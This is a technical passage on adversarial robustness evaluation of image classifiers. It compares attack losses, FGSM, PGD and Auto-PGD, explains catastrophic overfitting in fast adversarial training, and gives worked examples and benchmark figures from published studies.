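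They motivate it with a linear classifier that has one input coordinate and three classes. Class 1 can't overtake the true class anywhere within the budget, while class 2 overtakes it near the left end of the interval. The margin depends on whichever wrong class scores higher, so it falls from both ends to a minimum in the middle. A search that starts in the left half climbs to the left end and changes the label, but one that starts in the right half climbs to the right end, where the label stays the same. With two random starts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed because each objective is linear and the run targeting class 2 climbs to the left end. In a harder version, successful starts cover only a small part of the interval, and two random starts succeed 25% of the time.

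The earlier example with wrong classes A and B is similar. The strongest wrong class changes at δ = −0.1, so a random start between −1 and 1 falls on the useful side (δ < −0.1) 45% of the time. With two random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

To measure how often this happens without relying on a hand-picked example, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers, again with one input coordinate. They sampled weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, attacked the input 0 with a budget of 1, and treated the class with the highest logit at 0 as the true one. With three classes and two restarts, PGD on a single loss found a label flip in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes could overtake the true one, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one could. These figures imply that only one wrong class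 could overtake the true one in about half of the attackable cases. With more classes, the single loss also did worse when fewer of them could overtake the true one, as tends to happen with a robust classifier.

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation if the classifier is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex, and there is at least one run for each wrong class. Linearity matters because the lead of each wrong class is then a linear function of the input, with no local maxima where the search could get stuck. The margin and cross-entropy are convex functions of the input, and a convex function can have separate local maxima in several corners of the ball. The allowed set has to be convex because a search confined to a non-convex set can get stuck even when the function it maximises is linear. Gowal and colleagues draw two-dimensional cases of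 this kind in which the single margin loss finds a label change from more starting points than the targeted losses do, and shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

A second version of the theorem covers networks that behave linearly throughout the ball. No such guarantee exists for other networks. The 2019 theorem shows that gradient ascent reaches the maxima, but it applies to far fewer classifiers than the proposition by Robey and colleagues, which covers any classifier but assumes the maxima are found exactly.

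MultiTargeted seems to help more on trained networks that are closer to linear. On two CIFAR-10 models, with 180,000 gradient steps per image for each method, it lowered accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% and from 53.70% to 53.07%. On a model for the MNIST handwritten digits, PGD with a single loss lowered accuracy further with equal computation, to 88.21% against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues measured how the logit gradients vary around test images and found that the MNIST model was much less linear. They concluded that the number of random starts matters more than the loss for that model.

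BETA, the attack that Robey and colleagues derive from their proposition, raises the same set of leads as MultiTargeted, but works on all the wrong classes side by side instead of in successive restarts. It keeps one perturbation for each wrong class, updates each by gradient steps on its own lead, and returns the one with the largest lead.

### Comparisons with the optimiser held fixed

The usual benchmark for a new loss is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Two of them use Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One maximises cross-entropy and the other a targeted version of the logit ratio. The third, FAB, searches directly for small perturbations that change the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four changes its label. The combination takes at least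 4,900 steps per image.

Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD, changing only the loss between runs. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models after each attack, under ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. Lower accuracy means the attack flipped more labels. The last column gives the lowest accuracy known at the time, from combined attacks of 4,900 steps or more.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logit ratio | MIFPE | Lowest known |
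|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Robustness library | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 49.84 | 49.25 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.19 | 44.83 |

Cross-entropy is the worst choice on the first three models, but it beats both the margin and the logit ratio on the last two. Yu and Xu found that the hypersphere-embedding model's gaps are all below 1, so underflow can't explain why cross-entropy overstates its robustness by nearly eight points. But with such small gaps, cross-entropy spreads its gradient widely over the wrong classes, and MIFPE concentrates the gradient by scaling up the logits.

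In the October 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues compare losses on one small network for each of three datasets. Their CIFAR-100 model, which has 100 classes, classifies 65.45% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered this accuracy to 33.55% with cross-entropy and 28.85% with the logit ratio, taking five minutes with either loss. AutoAttack lowered it to 27.68% in 45 minutes. Changing the loss alone therefore closed four fifths of the gap between Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack. A minimum-margin attack, which works on the margin rather than on cross-entropy, lowered accuracy to 27.90% in two minutes.

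Cross-entropy finished 2.9 points above AutoAttack on the model with ten classes, 5.9 points above it on the model with 100 and 4.1 points above it on the model with 1000. Cross-entropy therefore did not get steadily worse as the number of classes rose, as the wider undecided interval that comes with more classes might suggest, though the three models also differ in other ways.

Xie and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They ran PGD and Auto-PGD for 100 steps with each of four losses: cross-entropy, the logit ratio, the logit margin and the probability margin. The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on every model under both optimisers. Accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than with the best of the other three losses, and the gap was largest on ImageNet, which has 1000 classes.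 On the eleven ImageNet models under PGD, cross-entropy beat the logit ratio on eight and the logit margin on three. But on a model that mixes the outputs of several networks, cross-entropy left accuracy almost eight points higher than the logit margin did.

The probability margin no longer wins on every model when more losses are compared. MIFPE and a variant of PGD that alternates between objectives during the run each beat it on 28 of the 29 models when all ran under plain PGD. The exception was the ImageNet model that mixes several networks, where MIFPE left accuracy at 62.53% and the probability margin lowered it to 59.20%. So the best loss in a published comparison may be only the best of those tested, and even a loss that wins on nearly every model can do badly on an unusual one.

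Xie and colleagues' attack, PMA, also alternates. For the first quarter of the steps it either raises the probability of the strongest wrong class or lowers that of the true class, switching at each restart. It then maximises the wrong class's probability minus the true class's. They took this two-stage procedure from an earlier attack that used the logit margin. With the same procedure, replacing the logit margin with the probability margin lowered accuracy on all 29 models, by 0.01 to 0.55 points. On the ImageNet models, PMA left accuracy 0.08 to 0.34 points higher than AutoAttack did, in about 3% of the running time.

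BETA comes similarly close to AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps per class, from one starting point, on nine CIFAR-10 models that other groups had published between 2021 and 2023. Its estimates were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, or 3 to 17 images in a test set of 10,000. BETA used about 270 steps per image, while AutoAttack uses several thousand. This result is due to the separate runs for each class rather than to BETA in particular, because targeted Auto-PGD with the same number of steps matched BETA on one model and did slightly better on the other eight.

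None of these experiments shows whether cross-entropy misses label flips because of the objective gap or the solver gap, since the reported accuracy would be the same either way.

### The cost of covering every class

Running a targeted attack for every incorrect class is practical with ten classes. ImageNet has 1000, so runs of 100 steps would need 99,900 gradient steps for one image, and about 500 million for the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. Evaluators therefore target only the incorrect classes with the highest logits at the original input. Xie and colleagues used nine targets, which reduces the total to 900 steps per image.

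This shortcut loses the guarantee even for a linear classifier. In the example with classes A and B, A starts with the higher logit but only B can overtake the true class, so an attack that targeted only the top wrong class would miss the label change. On trained networks, the shortcut seems to weaken the attack only slightly. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting just the two strongest wrong classes beat using a single loss, with the same amount of computation, on all three of their ImageNet models and three of four CIFAR-10 models.

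If there is time for only one run per image, the evidence favours a rescaled cross-entropy such as MIFPE, or a two-stage attack such as PMA. Both use more than one rival class, and MIFPE also works with logits of any size. PMA uses probabilities, so the logit gaps are worth checking first if the model is very confident. The logit margin is the simplest safeguard for such a model. The logit ratio is also unaffected by scale, but it usually did slightly worse than the margin in the fixed-optimiser comparisons. Plain cross-entropy is hard to justify as the only loss, although it needs no extra code and sometimes beats both the margin and the ratio.

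If there is time for a second attack, it should search differently from the first. Xie and colleagues tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models by adding one attack to PMA and counting the additional images whose labels flipped. Adding a cross-entropy run flipped at most 3 more per 10,000 images, while adding Auto-PGD, targeted at nine classes with the logit ratio as its loss, flipped between 5 and 52 more. PMA and targeted Auto-PGD together gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, in a quarter of the time. Adding 16 attacks to PMA one after another still flipped a few more labels. The final accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, and 0.99 points below on the tenth, which mixes several networks.

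## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient step per image, whereas the attacks compared so far take from a hundred to several thousand. Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for use inside a training loop. With only one step to examine, it is easy to see where the method goes wrong.

### Derivation

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the unaltered input x. For a small perturbation δ,

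L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

FGSM maximises the right-hand side over all perturbations with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The first term is constant, and Hölder's inequality limits the second to ε‖g‖₁, just as it limited the change in a linear margin. The perturbation

δ = ε·sign(g)

reaches this limit. A coordinate with zero gradient contributes nothing wherever it moves, and FGSM leaves it alone because sign(0) = 0. Under an ℓ2 budget the same argument gives ε·g/‖g‖₂, as Chan shows.

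Fixing ε in advance creates the budget gap. Using cross-entropy as L creates the objective gap when there are three or more classes, and replacing L with a linear function creates the solver gap. A two-class linear classifier has only the budget gap, because cross-entropy then rises with a linear margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this case with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No perturbation within that limit could have raised it further, but the result doesn't show whether ε = 0.05 would have been enough.

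### Steps that are too long

FGSM moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, however small the gradient is, so a success gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a neural network, a success at ε doesn't guarantee that a longer step in the same direction would also succeed.

Take a two-class classifier with one input coordinate, and suppose that the margin at a distance t in the gradient's direction is

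m(t) = −0.3 + 2t − 2.5t²

The label flips at t = 0.2, the margin peaks at 0.1 when t = 0.4, and the original label returns after t = 0.6. A step of ε = 0.8 therefore overshoots the flipped region. Extending the initial slope predicts a margin of 1.3 there, but the actual margin is −0.3, the same as at the start. With two classes, maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising the margin, so the linear approximation alone causes this miss.

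The margin that FGSM reaches can fall as ε grows, even though the highest margin in the ball can't. After a failure at 0.8, bisection over ε would never test 0.2, even if FGSM would succeed there.

This also happens on real networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked a normally trained ImageNet network with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2% at a budget of 4/255, stayed there at 8/255, and rose to 29.5% at 16/255. Since the largest ball contains the smaller ones, the last figure overstates robust accuracy by at least 2.3 percentage points. Even when average accuracy falls steadily as the step gets longer, the labels of individual images can change at a short step and change back at a longer one.

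The repair is simple. The attacker computes the gradient once, runs the classifier at c evenly spaced points along the step,

x + (j/c)·ε·sign(g), for j = 1, …, c

and keeps the shortest perturbation that flips the label. This needs no further gradients, only c runs of the classifier instead of one. With ε = 0.8 and c = 4, the example gives a flip at the first point, 0.2. Two points would find only the flip at 0.4, but bisection between 0 and 0.4 would then recover 0.2.

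A label change found this way is also within every larger budget. But the points all lie on one line through the input, and they can miss a region where the label changes if it is narrower than the spacing between them.

### Steps in the wrong direction

That line is a bad one for the three-class classifier on which a perfect cross-entropy solver fails in ℓ2. After a perturbation, the classifier's logits are 1 − δ₂ for the true class and −δ₁ and δ₁ for the two wrong ones, so the margin is |δ₁| + δ₂ − 1. In an ℓ∞ ball both coordinates can use the full budget at once, so the highest margin is 2ε − 1, at the corners (ε, ε) and (−ε, ε). The smallest ℓ∞ distance at which the label flips is therefore 0.5.

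Cross-entropy rises with both |δ₁| and δ₂, so its maximum is at the same two corners. An exact solver would flip the label at every budget of 0.5 or more, so there is no objective gap in this norm.

FGSM doesn't reach either corner. At the unaltered input, each wrong class has a probability of 0.21, and the cross-entropy gradient is

0.21·(−1, 1) + 0.21·(1, 1) = (0, 0.42)

The two wrong classes contribute opposite terms to the first coordinate of the loss gradient, and these cancel. FGSM therefore changes only the second coordinate, moving the input to (0, ε), where the margin is ε − 1. It needs ε = 1 to flip the label, twice the smallest distance that can flip it.

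| Budget ε | FGSM perturbation | Cross-entropy | Margin | Exact maximiser (one of two) | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.794 | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.862 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.970 | −0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.160 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.099 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.408 | 1 |

The failure here is due to the solver rather than the objective. Under an ℓ2 budget of up to 1, the objective is at fault, because the single gradient step also goes to (0, ε) and that point does maximise the cross-entropy.

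The label stays the same at every point (0, t) with t below 1, so testing shorter steps can't help and the direction has to change. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all classes. Aiming at one class avoids this problem. Class 3's lead over the true class has the gradient (1, 1), so targeting class 3 changes the label at a step size of 0.5.

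A small random shift before the gradient computation works too. At (0.01, 0), the gradient's first coordinate is slightly positive, and the sign function turns that into a full step. With ε = 0.5, the attack ends at (0.5, 0.5) after the point is moved back into the ball. So the exact cancellation depends on a perfectly symmetrical starting point, and a trained network is unlikely to reproduce it. Partial cancellation that leaves some coordinates with the wrong sign is a more realistic concern.

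### Networks trained on FGSM examples

FGSM can fail almost completely on a network trained against it. Such training can lower the loss by making the network robust, but also by making this particular step ineffective.

Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and attacked its last checkpoint with a budget of 8/255. The network correctly classified 75.43% of unaltered images and 94.22% of images altered by FGSM. Ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 1.49%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to zero.

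The FGSM figure can't be a robust accuracy, because the ball includes the unaltered image and so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. FGSM must have corrected the classifier's label on at least 18.79% of the images. Attacking only the images that were classified correctly to begin with stops the figure from exceeding ordinary accuracy, but doesn't make it a better estimate of robust accuracy. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports 95.1% accuracy under FGSM for a similar network, or 84.4% with this restriction. The restricted figure is almost the same as the network's ordinary accuracy of 84.5%, yet 50-step PGD reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

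This collapse is usually called catastrophic overfitting. It tends to happen suddenly, often within one epoch (a single pass over the training data), and accuracy under FGSM jumps as accuracy under PGD falls.

Kim and colleagues checked whether shorter steps would have exposed it. They tested 100 step lengths along the FGSM direction for each image and counted the images that kept their label at full length but lost it at a shorter one. Such images appeared in the 22nd epoch, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. They disappeared when the network temporarily recovered and returned when accuracy collapsed for good after the 72nd epoch. Networks trained with two-step PGD had no such images.

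Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that accuracy after the collapse was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM length, or 1.6/255, and rose as the step grew longer. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots a similar vulnerable interval in an FGSM-trained network. So the overshoot in the one-coordinate example occurs in practice, and training can make it typical.

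Kim and colleagues concluded that the step's fixed length, not its direction, caused the collapse. During training, they tried several step lengths on each image and used the shortest one that fooled the network. With three lengths, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 33.9% instead of 0.1%, and training took 3.9 hours instead of 3.2. Using the average of these lengths for every image did not prevent the collapse, so the length has to suit the individual image.

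But step length can't be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed one collapse batch by batch and saw a stage of about 250 batches in which ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to zero while single steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM length all became less effective. Short steps started to work only later, so testing several lengths during that stage would have missed most of the label changes that PGD found.

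They also trained a network with one step of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the boundary and adjusts the step length accordingly. That network collapsed too, but this time the steps became too short, and longer steps in the same direction still did more damage.

### Explanations of the collapse

Kurakin and colleagues had seen part of this problem in 2016. Their ImageNet network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images perturbed by FGSM at 8/255. They called this effect label leaking: FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. In support, they found that the effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label and with iterative attacks. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness.

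Label leaking explains how accuracy under attack can exceed ordinary accuracy, but even without label leaking, a network can resist a single step and remain fragile. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on steps towards the least likely class, which don't use the true label. It kept 74.5% accuracy against one such step at ε = 8/255, but only 3.0% when the attack repeated the step many times, hardly better than the 1.8% of a normally trained network. They had varied ε at random during training, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only at that value. The network was still fragile, which is another reason to doubt that step length alone is the cause.

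*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers an explanation that doesn't require the perturbation to carry information about the label. After one-step training, the gradient at the original image no longer resembles the gradient at the perturbed image, and a full step along the original image's gradient can lower the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training images with this property appear before the collapse. A penalty that discourages such images prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they help cause it than the timing alone.

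Another line of work looks at how the gradient is spread over the pixels. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in few coordinates. It is easy to see why that would matter for FGSM. With d coordinates, the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is

‖g‖₁ / (√d·‖g‖₂)

A small colour image has 3,072 coordinates. If 30 of them carry almost the entire gradient in equal parts, the cosine between the gradient and the sign step is about 0.1. FGSM still moves the other 3,042 by the full ε, which adds almost nothing to the predicted increase in loss and is very likely to run into curvature. The paper replaces the sign step with a step that moves coordinates further when their gradients are larger. Its recipe reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With the FGSM step, the same recipe collapsed in one of three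 runs.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning they had become perpendicular. This supports the batch-by-batch evidence that the FGSM step fails in direction as well as length.

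Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss changes so little, minimising it does almost nothing to move the weights back to where the network was robust.

The cause of the drift is less clear. Pan's theory treats it as random noise with no steady push, but Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training. Other recent papers propose possible causes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular label. This is close to the label-leaking idea of 2016. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features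 in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsing network loses almost all the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible, and the loss of features could just as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause.

Adding a few steps to the attack does not always expose a collapsed network. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten-step PGD changed most of the network's labels.

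## Many steps within a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient after each. Because its path can bend, PGD finds many label changes that a single step would miss. This narrows the solver gap, but the budget gap and the objective gap remain.

### One run, line by line

Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, with step size α, an attacker proceeds as follows.

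1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point in the norm ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ.
4. Project: cut every coordinate of δ back to between −ε and ε, then cut every pixel of x + δ back to its valid range.
5. Look up the label at x + δ, and store δ if the label has flipped.
6. Return to line 2, unless a flip has turned up or the steps have run out.
7. If there is still no flip, restart from a new random point.

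Under an ℓ2 budget, the step in line 3 is α·g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks any δ longer than ε to length ε. Line 5 adds almost no computation, because the next gradient already requires the logits at that point.

In n steps of size α, a coordinate can move by at most nα, so a run can reach the whole ball from any random start only if nα is at least 2ε. With α = ε/10, that takes 20 steps. Gowal and colleagues describe signed steps of about this size on cross-entropy as a popular default, but report that it was suboptimal on every model they had tested over a year. They suggest tuning the optimiser, step size and loss with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

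### Keep any flip, whatever its loss

Line 5 matters most for finding flips. Returning the last iterate or the one with the highest loss can discard a flip, although both choices seem natural because PGD increases the loss.

The three-class classifier on which maximising cross-entropy fails in ℓ2 is an example. Its margin is |δ₁| + δ₂ − 1, and at ε = 0.8 its cross-entropy is highest at (0, 0.8), where the label is unchanged. The table shows one PGD run from (0.6, 0.2) with steps of 0.2.

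| Step | δ | Cross-entropy | Margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.725 | −0.20 | no |
| 1 | (0.69, 0.38) | 0.851 | 0.07 | yes |
| 10 | (0.40, 0.69) | 0.952 | 0.09 | yes |
| 40 | (0.10, 0.79) | 0.969 | −0.11 | no |
| 100 | (0.01, 0.80) | 0.970 | −0.19 | no |

The first step flips the label, which stays flipped for about 20 steps and then changes back while the loss keeps rising. An evaluator who checks only the last iterate finds a flip after 10 steps but not after 100. Choosing the iterate with the highest loss also misses the flip after 100 steps. Only an evaluator who checks the label at every step records the flip in both cases.

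If the loss is the margin, the iterate with the highest loss changes the label whenever any iterate does, so it is enough to store that one. The last iterate may not change the label even if an earlier one did, because a step that is too long can carry the search out of the region where the label changes.

This mistake was common. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last iterate even if an earlier one had flipped the label. They call this a silent success, and they fix it with a wrapper that records the best point on the path, so the attack itself doesn't have to change. Gowal and colleagues' version of PGD likewise follows the gradient of a surrogate loss but chooses which iterate to keep by checking whether the classifier mislabels it.

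Maximising loss can still miss a label flip even if every iterate is checked, because checking finds only the flips that the path crosses. Starting from (0.1, 0), the same attack moves almost straight up to the edge of the ball and then along the edge to (0, 0.8), and no step flips the label.

### Leaving the line of symmetry

In an ℓ∞ ball, the same classifier has no objective gap, but FGSM needs ε = 1 to flip a label that a perturbation of size 0.5 can flip. Taking more steps or smaller ones from the unaltered input doesn't help. The first coordinate of the gradient is zero everywhere on the line δ₁ = 0, so every signed step raises only δ₂, and the run ends at (0, ε), the same point as FGSM.

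A random start breaks the symmetry, as a small random shift does for FGSM. With ε = 0.5, α = 0.125 and a start at (0.05, −0.3), the run reaches (0.5, 0.2) after four steps, with the first coordinate at its limit. After seven steps it reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is zero and the label flips. Starts with negative δ₁ lead to the other corner, (−0.5, 0.5). With enough steps, a run from almost any random start therefore finds the smallest perturbation that flips the label, but a run from the clean input misses it at every budget below 1.

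On a trained network, random starts are more often used because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues found that the maxima reached from different starts were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with lower loss between them. Restarts don't help if no start leads to a flip, and many are needed if few starts do. If 1% of random starts lead to a flip, the chance of finding one is 5% with five starts, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500.

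On CIFAR-10 models, Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts with a single loss eventually stopped lowering accuracy. One run for each wrong class lowered it more than hundreds of ordinary restarts did. They took this as a sign that, for some images, very few starting points lead to a changed label under the single loss.

### Step sizes and Auto-PGD

With a fixed step size, PGD can keep stepping over the perturbations that flip the label, even when the gradient points the right way. In the one-coordinate example used for FGSM, the margin is −0.3 + 2t − 2.5t², and values of t between 0.2 and 0.6 flip the label. With ε = 0.8 and a step size of 0.8, PGD jumps from 0 to 0.8, where the gradient reverses, and then back to 0. It repeats these two steps indefinitely and never flips the label. With a step size of 0.4, the first step reaches t = 0.4, where the margin peaks and the label flips.

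Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that the user has to choose only the number of steps. The first step size, η, is 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. Each update combines a gradient step with part of the previous move, a technique called momentum. Writing P for the projection, the ℓ∞ version computes

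z = P(δₜ + η·sign(g))

δₜ₊₁ = P(δₜ + 0.75(z − δₜ) + 0.25(δₜ − δₜ₋₁))

At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together during the run. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size η can shrink from 2ε to ε/64 by step 93. This lets the search explore the ball with long steps before refining the best point with shorter ones.

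Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six versions of fixed-step PGD for the same number of steps on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It did so on 37 with the margin and 35 with the logit ratio. It lost mainly on models where steps of 2ε worked best throughout, and these models had misleading gradients. The table gives average accuracy under attack for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

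| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The better step rule lowered average accuracy by one to two percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin lowered it by about 4.5 points under either step rule. These averages include models on which the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, so the typical difference between losses is probably smaller.

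Auto-PGD does not close the solver gap either. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) kept its step-size rule but changed the direction of each step, adding a multiple of the previous search direction to the current gradient. The multiple depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. When both attacks used the margin as the loss, the new attack flipped more labels than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models. On about three quarters of the models, one start of the new attack did at least as well as five starts of Auto-PGD. On one CIFAR-100 model, four extra restarts raised Auto-PGD's success rate from 69.28% to 69.50%, while the new attack reached 69.97% from a single start. So Auto-PGD was missing flips that a better search could find with the same loss, and restarting it recovered only some of them.

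### When the search has converged

Too few steps can make a weak model look robust. Pintor and colleagues cite two defences whose original evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Both turned out to be much less robust under stronger attacks. To detect unfinished runs, they track the best loss found so far. If the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement, they treat the run as unfinished and recommend more steps or a larger step size.

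A run can pass this test and still end at an input whose label hasn't changed. The 100-step run in the table above passes easily, because its loss hardly changes over the last ten steps. Every start in that ball leads to the same maximum at (0, 0.8), so the attacker needs to change the loss rather than add restarts, momentum or a shrinking step size.

Evidence from trained networks is harder to attribute to one gap. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switched between losses within a single 100-step run. This beat PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 robust models they tested. The result is consistent with an objective gap, but they also found that switching moved the search to more distant points, which would help an imperfect solver with any loss.

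### Ten steps against 200 on 42 encoders

An evaluator can measure the solver gap separately by keeping the objective fixed and changing only the amount of search. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, did this for 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder, using 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the correctly classified images among a fixed set of 994. The ℓ2 budget ε stayed at 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1, so "cross-budget" in the title refers to the number of steps.

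For each image, the attack maximised the lead of a single competitor over the true class. The competitor was the wrong class with the highest logit before the attack, and it stayed fixed throughout. PGD ran for 10 steps and for 200, with five starts at each of two step sizes. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under 10 steps but only 8.4% under 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer that learned its features without labels, lost only 2.0 percentage points. Both attacks had the same objective, so the drop of almost 52 points for ViT-B/16 comes from the longer search. Running 500 steps lowered the ViT-B/16 figure to 5.9%, so 200 steps had missed some label changes.

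Huang and colleagues then asked whether the 10-step results could have given a warning. They split each result into three quantities, all measured relative to the rise in the margin that a linear approximation predicts. In the sign convention used here, let m₀ be the competitor's margin on the clean image, which is negative, and let g be its gradient there. The predicted rise is

A = ε‖g‖₂

Let R₁ be the actual rise after one step of length ε along the gradient, and Rₖ the largest rise found after adding k-step PGD. The three quantities are

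- clean margin: λ = −m₀/A
- one-step shortfall: κ = (A − R₁)/A
- drift: ρₖ = (Rₖ − R₁)/A

The final margin is m₀ + Rₖ, which equals A(1 + ρₖ − λ − κ). The competitor's logit is at least as large as the true class's when λ + κ ≤ 1 + ρₖ. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves ρₖ, λ and κ unchanged, so they can be compared across encoders with different logit scales.

The following table gives a worked example for two images, using invented values. Both have a gradient of length 20, so A = 0.25 × 20 = 5.

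| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the clean image | −6 | −6 |
| Margin after one step | −5 | −1.5 |
| Margin after 10 steps | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Margin after 200 steps | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| Clean margin, λ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One-step shortfall, κ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Drift after 10 steps, ρ₁₀ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Drift after 200 steps, ρ₂₀₀ | 1.1 | 0.02 |

For image 1, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 5, but one step achieves only 1, a shortfall of 4/5. Ten steps achieve 4.5, so the drift is 3.5/5. The final margin is 5 × (1 + 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.8) = −1.5, and the label survives. Image 2 has the same margin after 10 steps, but it reaches that margin in one step, and further search adds almost nothing. A record of which labels survived 10 steps doesn't distinguish the two images, although 200 steps flip the first label and not the second.

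The same pattern appears in the real data. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues ran 500-step attacks on the images that had survived 200 steps. Of the images with both a large shortfall and a large drift, 79 of 283 flipped, compared with none of the 478 where both were small. Drift seems to measure how far the search has to turn away from the initial gradient. In 600 saved attacks, it rose and fell almost exactly with the part of the gain that came from moving off that gradient's line.

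The comparison across encoders used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The share of predictions that survived 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the loss between 10 and 200 steps, compared with 0.811 for median drift after 10 steps. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 percentage points. Choosing the 11 encoders with the highest drift for a longer attack would have found 11 of these 17, whereas choosing the 11 with the best 10-step survival would have found only 5, about as many as a random choice.

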